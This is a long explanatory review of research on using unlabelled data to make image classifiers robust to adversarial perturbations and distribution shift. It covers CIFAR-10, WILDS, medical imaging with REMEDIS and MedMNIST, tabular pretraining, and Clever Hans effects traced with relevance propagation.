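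But the gap depends on the data. In a second data model, where every entry is either +1 or −1, the classifier can undo small changes by rounding each entry to the nearer value, so it needs no more examples for robust classification than for ordinary classification. This may be why networks resist attacks much better on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white, than on colour photographs.

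### Unlabelled examples in place of labelled ones

Two groups independently showed in 2019 that the additional examples don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*) and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*) both applied self-training to the model of Schmidt and colleagues.

Suppose the teacher labels a share p of the unlabelled examples correctly. Averaging those examples with their pseudo-labels gives roughly

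(2p − 1)θ* + noise,

and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. A teacher that is right two thirds of the time leaves a third of θ*. The student's weights are shorter than they should be, but they point in nearly the right direction, and the sign of w·x depends only on direction. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example and a multiple of ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for 1% error under attack.

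The teacher's mistakes do little harm here because they fall evenly on both classes and largely cancel out. In the example of the darker stain, the teacher's mistakes all came from labelling healthy patches as tumours, so they moved the boundary. The theory assumes that the unlabelled examples come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover a change of stain.

Irrelevant examples also increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. Carmon and colleagues considered an unlabelled set in which only a share α of the examples is relevant to the task. The number of relevant examples needed then rises by a factor of 1/α. If half are relevant, the developer needs twice as many relevant examples and four times as many examples in total.

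Uesato and colleagues also give a reason that doesn't depend on this mathematical model. A model's error under attack is at most its error on unaltered inputs plus the share of inputs on which an attack can change its answer. Measuring that share requires no labels, only the model's answers before and after the attack. It was also the larger of the two on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network was 87% accurate on unaltered images and 46% accurate under attack.

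### Photographs and house numbers

To test the idea on photographs, Carmon and colleagues took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10's creators had chosen their pictures by hand. Most of the collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the team trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else and used its scores to select 50,000 images for each of the ten. They trained the teacher in the ordinary way, because it only had to label unaltered images, and trained the student to resist attacks.

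| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial self-training, 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, same extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The extra images improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked photographs only when the student model also trained against attacks. Ordinary self-training on the same images produced the most accurate classifier of unaltered photographs, but it had no resistance to attacks.

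A test on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, compared pseudo-labels with real ones. Training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% accuracy under attack. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using true labels for those extra images raised it only to 86.4%.

On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 labels and the 500,000 unlabelled images gave higher robust accuracy than training with all 50,000 labels and no extra images. Using 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of using 500,000, so the returns diminished. Cropping and recolouring the labelled images more aggressively, which needs no extra images, did essentially nothing to improve robustness.

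The gain also appeared in a test that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, and a mathematical argument guarantees that no small change to the image can alter the result. For changes of up to 2 steps per pixel, Carmon and colleagues could guarantee correct answers on 63.8% of CIFAR-10's test images when they trained with the extra images and 58.6% when they trained without them.

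Uesato and colleagues started with far fewer labels. The table shows accuracy under a 20-step attack.

| Dataset and number of labels | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With true labels for the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels, 32,000 more images | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels, 60,000 more images | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

Adding unlabelled images gave about 94% of the accuracy gain that true labels gave on CIFAR-10, and 91% on SVHN. Uesato and colleagues claim more than 95%, but they seem to have calculated the ratio of the final accuracies rather than of the gains.

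They also deliberately made the pseudo-labels worse by training the teacher on fewer examples. Even when the teacher was wrong on 48% of images, the student's accuracy under attack was 6.3 points higher than that of the best model trained without unlabelled data. An image of a cat labelled "dog" can still help a network learn to give the same answer before and after an attack. Teacher errors did much more harm in self-training for ordinary accuracy. Each additional point of teacher error lowered the student's accuracy by 0.78 points, so the student copied most of its teacher's mistakes.

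The source of the unlabelled images mattered too. When Uesato and colleagues drew the 32,000 images from Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, still far above the 32.5% reached without unlabelled images. When they used all of CIFAR-10's labels, adding 500,000 images from Tiny Images instead of 200,000 lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 78.3% on unaltered images and from 53.4% to 49.0% under a stronger attack. They attribute this to the greater number of irrelevant pictures in the larger set.

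Carmon and colleagues benefited from adding 500,000 images from the same collection. Their eleventh class may have excluded more irrelevant images than the method used by Uesato and colleagues, who discarded images whose search terms didn't match and then ranked the rest with a classifier that had only the ten classes. The two groups also trained their student models differently, so the selection method is only one possible explanation for the different results.

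### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Results from different attacks are hard to compare. The best network of Uesato and colleagues scored 63.7% under the 20-step attack but 56.3% under the stronger one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore runs the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 model, trained with 300 million synthetic images, was 93.7% accurate on unaltered images and 73.7% accurate under attack. The next model had scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.1%.

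Accuracy under adversarial attack has risen since 2019, and much of the rise came with larger training sets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which this accuracy grew with larger networks and synthetic datasets but levelled off near 90%. Part of the remaining error came from images that the attack had altered so much that people misclassified them too. Low-quality synthetic images also limited the benefit of adding more.

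Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for robust models compared with an ordinary model of exactly the same design. The robust ImageNet models averaged only 46.7% accuracy under attack, even though the attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 steps instead of 8.

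### Eight datasets with natural shifts

The results of Taori and colleagues suggest that a model that resists small pixel changes isn't necessarily better prepared for data from a new hospital. Sagawa and colleagues tested whether unlabelled data helps with shifts that arise in real use. For version 2.0 of WILDS, they added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets. They kept the labelled data the same, so any difference in accuracy would come from the new examples or the methods for using them.

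They ran more than 600 experiments. Besides the three versions of self-training, they tested two methods that try to remove differences between domains, such as hospitals, from the representation. CORAL penalises differences between two domains in their average representation and in how the representation's entries vary together. DANN trains an additional classifier to tell the domains apart and penalises the representation when the classifier succeeds. They also pretrained models on unlabelled images with SwAV, a contrastive algorithm that sorts images into clusters and trains the model to place altered copies of an image in the same cluster, and then fine-tuned them on the labelled images.

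The table covers three image datasets. Shi and colleagues also used two of them, Camelyon17 (tumour slides) and FMoW (satellite images). Scores for the third, iWildCam, are macro F1, which averages performance over animal species so that rare ones count as much as common ones. All models in the table, except those in the first row, were trained on randomly altered images.

| Method | Camelyon17, familiar hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, new cameras |
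|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no alterations | 85.8% | 70.8% | 33.7% | 30.6 |
| Labels only | 90.6% | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 90.4% | 77.9% | 34.1% | 27.9 |
| DANN | 86.9% | 68.4% | 34.6% | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3% | 67.7% | 33.7% | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 91.3% | 71.0% | 32.1% | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2% | 86.7% | 37.8% | 32.1 |
| SwAV pretraining | 92.3% | 91.4% | 36.3% | 29.0 |
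| True labels for the unlabelled images | – | – | 58.7% | 44.0 |

On Camelyon17, SwAV nearly closed the gap between familiar and new hospitals. Its results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points against 7.4 for training on labels only. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, however, self-supervised networks with ordinary heads beat the supervised one by less than 2 points at the new hospital. The choice of unlabelled images probably explains much of the difference, because Sagawa and colleagues pretrained on slides from the new hospital, while Shi and colleagues used only slides from the familiar ones. The algorithms and the fine-tuning also differed.

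FixMatch and Pseudo-Label lost 11 and 14 points at the new hospital compared with training on labels only. Both did slightly better at the familiar hospitals, so a developer who checked only those would have thought that self-training had helped. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that constantly renewing the pseudo-labels caused the losses, since Noisy Student also uses pseudo-labels and heavy alterations but gets its pseudo-labels from a fully trained teacher. This explanation fits the darker-stain example, in which a teacher that was mostly wrong on the new patches produced a worse student, but it is incomplete because a fully trained teacher can be mostly wrong too.

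Without any unlabelled data, the alterations alone raised accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%. They included random colour changes, which resemble the differences in staining between hospitals. Changing the colours could have removed information that helps to identify tumours, but on these slides the benefit was greater than any such loss.

On FMoW, the best method, Noisy Student, gained 3.0 points over training on the labelled images alone. Adding true labels for the unlabelled images gained 23.9 points, so Noisy Student achieved about an eighth of that gain. On SVHN, by contrast, pseudo-labels did almost as well as true ones.

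On iWildCam, no method did better than training on the labelled data alone, even with 819,120 unlabelled photographs from 3,215 additional cameras. True labels for the extra photographs would have raised the score by 11.8 points, so the photographs contained useful information that none of the methods could extract without labels.

### Poverty, wheat, molecules and text

The unlabelled methods helped even less on the other five datasets. On PovertyMap, where a model estimates a region's wealth from satellite images, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.49 with labels only. It fell to 0.45 with SwAV, 0.42 with Noisy Student and 0.30 with FixMatch. On GlobalWheat, where a model finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields, the score was 50.5% with labels only, 49.3% with Noisy Student and 42.7% with Pseudo-Label.

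The task in the molecule dataset is to predict how a compound will behave in biological tests. Models are scored by average precision, which is higher when they rank active compounds above inactive ones. Training on labels alone scored 28.3%, compared with 27.5% for Noisy Student and 19.7% for Pseudo-Label. The unlabelled set had about 5 million molecules, including many with the same kinds of chemical skeleton as the test molecules, so its size and source don't easily explain why it failed to help.

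Two datasets, CivilComments and Amazon, consist of text. CivilComments groups comments by the people they mention and measures how well a model recognises toxic comments in the group where it does worst. In Amazon, the model predicts the star rating of a review and is scored on its accuracy for reviewers at the 10th percentile, so a good score requires accuracy even for people whose writing the model handles relatively badly.

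| Training | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 66.6% | 54.2% |
| Pseudo-Label | 66.9% | 52.3% |
| More pretraining on missing words | 65.7% | 53.9% |
| True labels for the unlabelled texts | 69.4% | 56.4% |

Earlier work had found that further pretraining to predict missing words helps a language model adapt to new subjects, such as biomedical papers. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT's original training texts already resembled online comments and reviews, so more pretraining on them helped little. Even true labels improved results by only 2 or 3 points. These datasets seem difficult because ordinary training neglects some groups, which more data of the same kind doesn't fix.

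A programming mistake could also explain so many poor results. To check for one, Sagawa and colleagues ran their image methods on a standard test in which a model learns from photographs and then classifies sketches. All except CORAL beat training on labelled data alone, and FixMatch did very well. The methods worked on the kind of shift researchers had developed them for, but mostly failed on the others.

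### Why self-training helped in one case and not the other

The most important difference is what the pseudo-labels were for. In the experiments on attacks, the teacher labelled unaltered images much like those it had trained on, and it was usually right. The student's main problem was instability, and even a wrong label can help reduce it. On WILDS, the teacher had to label the shifted images. The student needed correct answers on those images, and a student tends to copy its teacher's errors.

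The match between labelled and unlabelled data also matters. Carmon and colleagues searched for images that resembled CIFAR-10, and the extra SVHN images came with the dataset. In WILDS, the two clear successes were Camelyon17 and FMoW, where the unlabelled images came from the new hospital and the new period. For iWildCam, they came from cameras in neither the training set nor the test set. Sagawa and colleagues think this may be why methods that work on more closely matched images failed there. However, unlabelled data from the test conditions isn't enough by itself, since PovertyMap, GlobalWheat, Amazon and the molecule dataset also had it, without clear success.

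Most of the methods also need a way to alter an input without changing its correct answer. In adversarial training, the attack does this, and the model is trained on the same kind of alteration it is tested on. A random colour change imitates another hospital's stain fairly well. But cropping a picture of a wheat field can cut off the wheat heads that the model should mark, and researchers have no equally well-tested way to alter a molecule or a sentence. PovertyMap's satellite images have seven colour channels instead of three, and the alterations that worked on ordinary photographs had no effect on them.

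Finally, a developer has to choose settings such as the weight w and the learning rate, and poor choices can undo the benefit. A developer who wants to resist attacks can test settings on any number of realistic cases made by attacking labelled images, but nobody can make labelled slides from a new hospital this way. Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled data from a separate domain, such as a fourth hospital for Camelyon17. Many developers would not have such data, so the disappointing results came under fairly favourable conditions. Even with such data, the best settings for one hospital may not suit the next.

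### Training without labels on the shifted images

In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) tested a method that assigns no pseudo-labels. It builds on model soups, in which developers fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model and average their parameters. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the copies.

Fuller and colleagues started from a masked autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet. They continued its training on unlabelled images with noise, blur and other damage, using four learning rates to get four models. They fine-tuned each of these several times on clean, labelled ImageNet images and averaged the results. The damaged images came from two test sets, ImageNet-C and LAION-C. The researchers used half of each set for training without labels and the other half for testing.

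| Images for the added training without labels | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Clean ImageNet | 79.1% | 32.3% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 79.0% | 35.7% | 23.3% |
| LAION-C | 78.9% | 32.6% | 29.5% |

Each model trained on damaged images beat the one trained on clean images on its own kinds of damage, by 3.4 points on ImageNet-C and 6.6 on LAION-C. The comparison is inexact because the clean-image model averaged copies trained with four different self-supervised algorithms, on a different training schedule, while the others used only masked autoencoding. Fine-tuning on clean images afterwards didn't erase the gain, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. However, training on one set of damaged images added less than half a point on the other.

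A simpler version, which averages only models that share one round of label-free training, reached 35.1% on ImageNet-C and 27.4% on LAION-C, so most of the gain came from the damaged images rather than from combining different rounds of label-free training. Averaging also helped, since the best single model trained on ImageNet-C's images scored only 31.4% on that set.

These conditions were favourable in the same way as those in the experiments on attacks. The damaged pictures still showed ImageNet's classes, and the developers had thousands of unlabelled examples of the exact damage the model would face. Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that such images may be unavailable and that their other gains were about 1 point or less. When they trained without labels on clean images from 21 smaller tasks and then tested on damaged ones, average accuracy rose from 34.6% to 35.1%, but accuracy on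 noisy images fell by about a point.

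## Medical images with few labels and rare classes

Hospitals take scans every day, but labelling one may require a specialist, a biopsy or a wait of several years to learn what happened to the patient. When a model loses accuracy at a new hospital, the usual remedy is to collect and label images there. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) describes REMEDIS, a Google method that uses unlabelled medical images to reduce the labelling needed at the new hospital.

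### Everyday photographs first, then scans

REMEDIS starts with a network trained to classify JFT-300M, Google's private collection of several hundred million labelled photographs. Developers then train it further on unlabelled medical images of the relevant kind, using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. Next they fine-tune it on labelled medical images from one site. If they have labelled images from a new site, they can fine-tune it again.

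The method therefore uses a huge number of labels, but nearly all describe everyday photographs and can be made without a doctor. In the main comparison, the supervised model also started from JFT-300M and skipped only the SimCLR stage, so any difference should come from the unlabelled medical images. A weaker supervised model started from ImageNet.

| Task | Original labelled images | New setting | Unlabelled images for SimCLR |
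|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US teledermatology service | Australian skin cancer clinics | 207,032 photographs |
| Diabetic macular oedema (fluid in the central retina) | Thailand | Australia | 2.3 million retinal photographs |
| Chest X-ray findings | Stanford | US National Institutes of Health | Two public X-ray collections |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer patients | Bowel cancer patients in Graz | 50 million tissue patches |
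| Five-year survival in bowel cancer | Graz, 1984–2007 | Graz, 2008–2013 | The same 50 million patches |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | UK | Chicago | UK and Indian mammograms |

None of the unlabelled images came from the new settings. This makes the test harder than the Camelyon17 test, where SwAV did so well using unlabelled slides from the new hospital.

### Labels needed at the new site

For skin conditions, the score is top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right condition is among the model's three best guesses. The other tasks use AUROC, which measures how reliably a model scores patients with the condition above those without it. The last column gives the share of the new site's labels that REMEDIS needed to match the supervised model trained on all of them.

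| Task | Supervised, no new labels | REMEDIS, no new labels | Supervised, all new labels | REMEDIS, all new labels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 75.5% | 76.3% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 33% |
| Macular oedema | 71.8% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 81.6% | 7% |
| Chest X-rays | 78.5% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 83.5% | 17% |
| Lymph nodes | 79.1% | 87.6% | 90.5% | 95.8% | 6% |
| Survival | 66.4% | 71.2% | 76.0% | 79.8% | 14% |
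| Mammograms | 71.1% | 72.5% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 9% |

Without local labels, REMEDIS led the supervised model by 8.5 points on lymph nodes and 4.8 on survival, but by less than 1.5 on the other four tasks. It still needed local labels. On skin conditions, they improved its performance by 10.1 points, whereas its lead over the supervised model without them was only 0.8 points.

The share in the last column also depends on how much the supervised model gained from the new labels. On macular oedema, all the Australian labels raised its score by only 3.7 points, which made that score easy for REMEDIS to match. The model that started from ImageNet did slightly better there, at 76.1%.

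The 2023 journal version, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging*, gives the range as 1% to 33%. Azizi and Culp (2023) express this as 3 to 100 times less data in their blog post, *Robust and efficient medical imaging with self-supervision*. The shares in the table come from the preprint's cost analysis and imply a reduction of about 3 to 17 times.

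Azizi and colleagues also counted how many labelled images from the new site each model needed to perform as well as clinicians. To reach the lower end of the clinicians' range on chest X-rays, the model that started from ImageNet needed 11,959, the one that started from JFT-300M needed 2,630, and REMEDIS needed 1,179. Most of that reduction came from starting with a larger set of labelled photographs. On survival, where the target was the upper end of the range, the models needed 1,826, 380 and 43, so the unlabelled tissue images cut the number by a larger factor than the extra labelled photographs did.

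The choice of contrastive algorithm seems to matter less here than in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Azizi and Culp report that three alternatives to SimCLR also reduced the data needed on the skin, retina and X-ray tasks. All of them started from the same kind of pretrained network, which may have made their results more similar.

### The saving in specialists' hours

To estimate the work saved, Azizi and colleagues multiplied the number of training images at each new site by a typical labelling time.

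| Task | Images | Time per image | Hours for all labels | Hours with REMEDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 17,322 | 1 minute | 289 | 96 |
| Macular oedema | 2,524 | 5.75 minutes | 242 | 18 |
| Chest X-rays | 27,978 | 2 minutes | 948 | 159 |
| Lymph nodes | 17,904 | 10 minutes | 2,984 | 172 |
| Survival | 3,873 | 10 minutes | 645 | 91 |
| Mammograms | 17,178 | 6 minutes | 1,718 | 149 |

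The total falls from 6,826 hours to 685. At assumed US wages of $138 to $205 an hour, this saves about $1 million across the six tasks. The saving could be higher, because developers often pay for three to ten opinions on each medical image.

With no new labels, REMEDIS scored 79.8% on chest X-rays and 72.5% on mammograms, below the 82.5% and 73.4% that the supervised model scored with all the new labels. These figures contradict Azizi and colleagues' statement that REMEDIS matched the supervised model on both tasks without any new images. The hours above therefore use the shares from the cost analysis.

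For most of the tasks, the hours of work are hypothetical. The Australian skin labels and the mammogram labels relied on biopsies, the retinal labels on a second kind of scan, the X-ray labels on software that read radiologists' existing reports, and the survival labels on what happened to the patients. A hospital with good records might get such labels with little extra specialist time, but other hospitals might have to wait for them. Needing fewer patients shortens recruitment, but five-year outcomes still require five years of follow-up.

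### Eight methods on eleven datasets

REMEDIS used far more unlabelled images than most hospitals could collect. Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, tested self-supervised training in a more modest setting. They used eleven datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images that includes X-rays, CT scans, tissue slides and photographs of the retina. For each dataset, they pretrained networks with eight self-supervised methods on the training images alone, then froze the networks and used the labels to train a linear head on top.

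Bundele and colleagues report in a 2024 preprint that self-supervised training beat supervised training on 7 of the 11 datasets when both started from random parameters. Their detailed results show that this count uses the best of the eight methods on each dataset. MoCo v3, the strongest method overall, beat supervised training on only four. The table shows accuracy with all labels for six of the datasets.

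| Dataset | Training images | Supervised | MoCo v3 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Retinal photographs | 1,080 | 52.1% | 47.8% | 52.5% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 4,708 | 84.3% | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Colon tissue | 89,996 | 91.5% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Retinal cross-sections | 97,477 | 83.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Kidney cells | 165,466 | 70.0% | 59.7% | 59.7% |

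Four of the seven wins were by less than half a point, so a developer who had to choose one method in advance could easily have missed out on them. The loss on kidney cells was over 10 points. Part of the gap may come from the heads, since supervised training adjusted the whole network to the labels, while the self-supervised networks stayed frozen.

Starting from a network trained on ImageNet helped more consistently. Bundele and colleagues averaged the results of all the networks they transferred to each dataset, and found that it raised the accuracy of self-supervised models on every one, by between 1.9% on pneumonia and 13.2% on retinal cross-sections. It also helped supervised models, raising their accuracy on skin lesions from 74.7% to 82.8%. The best self-supervised method without ImageNet reached 74.8% on skin lesions. This agrees with the REMEDIS results, in which much of the benefit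 came from labelled photographs.

### From all the labels to one in a hundred

Bundele and colleagues also trained the heads on 10% and 1% of the labels. For five of the methods, with a ResNet-50 that started from random parameters, cutting the labels to 1% lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 7.1 points on average. The drop varied widely between datasets. On colon tissue, where 1% is still about 900 images, accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points. On one set of abdominal CT slices, where 1% is about 139 images for 11 organs, accuracy fell by 14 to 22 points.

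A small drop can also mean that the model had learned little to begin with. BYOL lost only 0.1 points on breast ultrasound, where 1% of the training set is about five images. With all the labels, its accuracy was 73.2%, but its AUROC was 53.2%, barely better than guessing. This suggests the model predicted the more common class for nearly every patient.

Starting from ImageNet gave higher average accuracy at all three label levels, and the benefit was greatest when labels were scarce. Among methods that started from ImageNet, DINO did best with few labels, although it had been among the weakest without ImageNet.

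### Transfer and noticing unfamiliar scans

To test whether the representations transferred to other datasets, Bundele and colleagues pretrained a network on one dataset and trained a new head on each of the others. Compared with pretraining on the target dataset itself, five leading methods lost on average between 3% and 10% of their accuracy when pretrained on colon tissue, and between 13% and 43% when pretrained on the 546 breast ultrasound images. A hospital with only a few hundred unlabelled images may therefore do better with a network pretrained on someone else's larger collection.

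In a separate test, the system had to notice when an image came from a different dataset. For an image x with representation f(x), Bundele and colleagues measured its distance from the centre μ_c of each known class c,

D(x, c) = √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ],

where Σ describes how widely the representations of training images spread around their class centres. The distance to the nearest centre is the image's strangeness score. If representations had only one entry, with a class centre at 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an image at 16 would be 3 units away. Computing the class centres requires labels, so this detector isn't label-free even when the network is.

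Average AUROC with a randomly initialised ResNet-50 ranged from 85% for BYOL to 93% for NNCLR, a contrastive method that also matches similar images. Many of these tasks were easy, such as telling a chest X-ray from a picture of blood cells. A hospital would also want to detect an unknown disease in a familiar kind of scan, which is much harder.

The changes that improved detection often did little to improve accuracy. A small vision transformer detected unfamiliar datasets better than ResNet-50 with every method, but ResNet-50 was more accurate on 8 of the 11 datasets. Pretraining on a mixture of CT scans, colon tissue and chest X-rays improved detection in most comparisons but did not clearly improve accuracy. Combining three sets of abdominal CT slices improved accuracy and transfer but generally made detection worse.

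Starting from ImageNet-trained parameters was also less reliable for detecting unfamiliar images than for classification. It helped when the familiar dataset was small, such as breast ultrasound or retinal photographs, but SimCLR, MoCo v3 and two other methods detected unfamiliar images better when ResNet-50 started from random parameters. Bundele and colleagues describe several differences between ImageNet networks trained with and without labels as significant, but the 95% intervals they report all include zero. On breast ultrasound, for example, the difference was −12 ± 18 points.

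### Why rare diseases are harder

Medical datasets often contain far more examples of some conditions than others. The original skin dataset for REMEDIS covered 419 conditions, but the model learned to name only the 26 most common and put the other 393 into a single class called "Other". This task therefore doesn't test whether the model can distinguish the rarer conditions from one another.

Even a single rare class can make most of a model's alarms false. In the UK mammogram test set, 249 of 12,448 cases (2%) had cancer. Suppose a model catches 80% of the cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of the healthy cases. It flags about 199 cancers and 2,440 healthy cases, so only about 1 alarm in 13 is correct. During training, Azizi and colleagues repeated each cancer case ten times, which gave cancers more weight but didn't show the model any new kinds of cancer.

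In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, unbalanced pretraining data harmed contrastive networks less than supervised ones. Espis, Marzi and Diciotti (2025), in *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*, describe a similar result by Liu and colleagues from 2021. The imbalance ratio is

r = share of the rarest class / share of the most common class,

so r = 1 means a balanced set. Zhong and colleagues' unbalanced ImageNet set, with 5 to 1,280 images per class, has an r of about 0.004. Liu and colleagues used the same ratio on ImageNet, among others, and measured the share of accuracy lost when the pretraining set was unbalanced instead of balanced, with the same number of images. The loss was much smaller for MoCo v2 and SimSiam than for supervised training.

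A possible reason is that a network can learn features from common classes that rare classes share. Training a network to match altered copies of common skin lesions encourages it to represent borders, colours and textures, some of which also appear in rare lesions. Supervised training only requires features that separate the labelled classes, and the rare classes provide few examples to influence which features the network learns.

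As with the FMoW satellite images, though, the model that loses less isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

Training without labels may cause problems when one class is rare. Espis and colleagues cite Assran and colleagues, who found that several self-supervised methods, including SimCLR and VICReg, tend to learn features that divide the data into groups of equal size. This suits ImageNet, whose classes are fairly even in size. But with 990 healthy scans and 10 diseased ones, dividing the scans into two equal groups would mean separating healthy patients by something other than disease, perhaps age or the type of scanner.

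### When supervised training won

Espis and colleagues tested the methods with little data of any kind, as is the case in many hospitals. The four tasks, with the average number of training images when all labels were available, were judging from brain scans whether someone was over 20 (843), detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans (771), detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays (1,214), and detecting retinal disease linked to abnormal blood vessels (33,484). They varied the share of images with labels and the balance between the two classes, and repeated the training with different random starting points.

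Every model started from random parameters. The researchers pretrained the self-supervised models on the same images they later used for fine-tuning. For pretraining, they used VICReg, which matches altered copies of an image, and a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of an image. Supervised and self-supervised models got the same image alterations, so the choice of alterations did not favor either group.

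In most experiments on the small training sets, supervised training outperformed self-supervised training, even when only some of the images had labels. The difference from REMEDIS is probably due to scale. Its SimCLR stage for retinal images used 2.3 million images, about 2,700 times as many as the average training set for the age task, and started from a network already trained on photographs.

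A study by Wolf and colleagues, which Espis and colleagues summarise, also suggests that scale matters. Wolf and colleagues pretrained networks on 244,527 unlabelled slices from lung scans, then fine-tuned them on as few as 145 labelled images. Every pretraining method beat training from scratch. The unlabelled set was about seven times the size of Espis and colleagues' largest training set and at least 200 times the size of each of their three small ones.

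Severe class imbalance can cancel the benefit of self-supervised pretraining even with more images. Espis and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues on lung nodules, with at least 5,000 training examples. Pretraining did worse than training from scratch both when the classes were extremely unbalanced and when they were relatively balanced, although it improved results for the rare class. A hospital that mainly wants to catch rare cases might accept that trade-off.

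### Tables with few labels and missing values

Hospitals also store much of their data in tables of ages, test results and diagnoses, often with gaps. In *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?*, Mazrouei (2026) tested a version of fill-in-the-blank training on 14 public tables from various fields. Mazrouei hid about 30% of the available values, pretrained a network to restore them, and then fine-tuned it on 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels.

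Pretraining raised average AUROC by 0.7 points with 5% of the labels and 0.6 points with 10%, but lowered it by 0.3 points with 20%. None of these differences was statistically significant. With 10% of the labels, a random forest (an older method that combines many decision trees) scored 90.2% without pretraining, slightly above the pretrained network's 89.5%.

With 5% of the labels, pretraining a model to restore hidden values helped on 7 of the 10 tables with almost no missing numbers, but on only 1 of the 4 with more, even though this training might seem especially suited to tables with gaps. The groups are too small, and differ in too many other ways, to establish why.

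Pretraining looked more useful when values went missing only after training. When Mazrouei deleted 30% of the test values at random, the pretrained networks scored 2.5 points higher on average than networks trained from scratch. The difference had a p-value of 0.0295, which would normally count as significant. However, this was one of four main tests, and running several makes a chance result more likely. Because this p-value was the smallest of the four, the correction multiplied it by four, to 0.118. Without one of the tables, the average gain also fell to 1.4 points.

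Random variation also affected a test of the method's design. One part of the loss trains the network to give similar representations to two damaged copies of the same row. With one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), removing this part seemed to improve results on the four tables with missing values. When Mazrouei repeated the pretraining with three seeds, the average effect was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.625).

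## Unsupervised models that are right for the wrong reasons

A model can classify an image correctly because of something irrelevant in it, and ordinary accuracy figures won't reveal this. Researchers call it a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's small, involuntary movements. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't.

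Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the same effect in models trained without labels. Developers build many systems on a few pretrained models, so a fault in one could affect every system built on it.

### Tracing a score back to pixels

Their main tool is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, had used on classifiers. LRP starts from a network's output f(x) and works backwards. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the output among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. When it reaches the image, every pixel p has a score Rₚ, and the scores add up to the output:

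Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

A pretrained model has no class prediction to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explain the similarity between two images instead. They measure similarity as the dot product of the images' representations, Φ(x)·Φ(x′). BiLRP, an extension of LRP, runs LRP on every entry of both representations and multiplies the results, which gives a score for each pair of pixels, one from each image.

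Suppose two X-rays have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. LRP traces the first X-ray's 3 partly to printed letters (2) and partly to the lungs (1). It traces the second X-ray's 2 entirely to letters, and the final 1 in both representations to the lungs. Letters paired with letters then contribute 2 × 2 = 4 to the similarity, which is more than half of it. Lungs paired with letters contribute 1 × 2 = 2, and lungs paired with lungs contribute 1 × 1 = 1.

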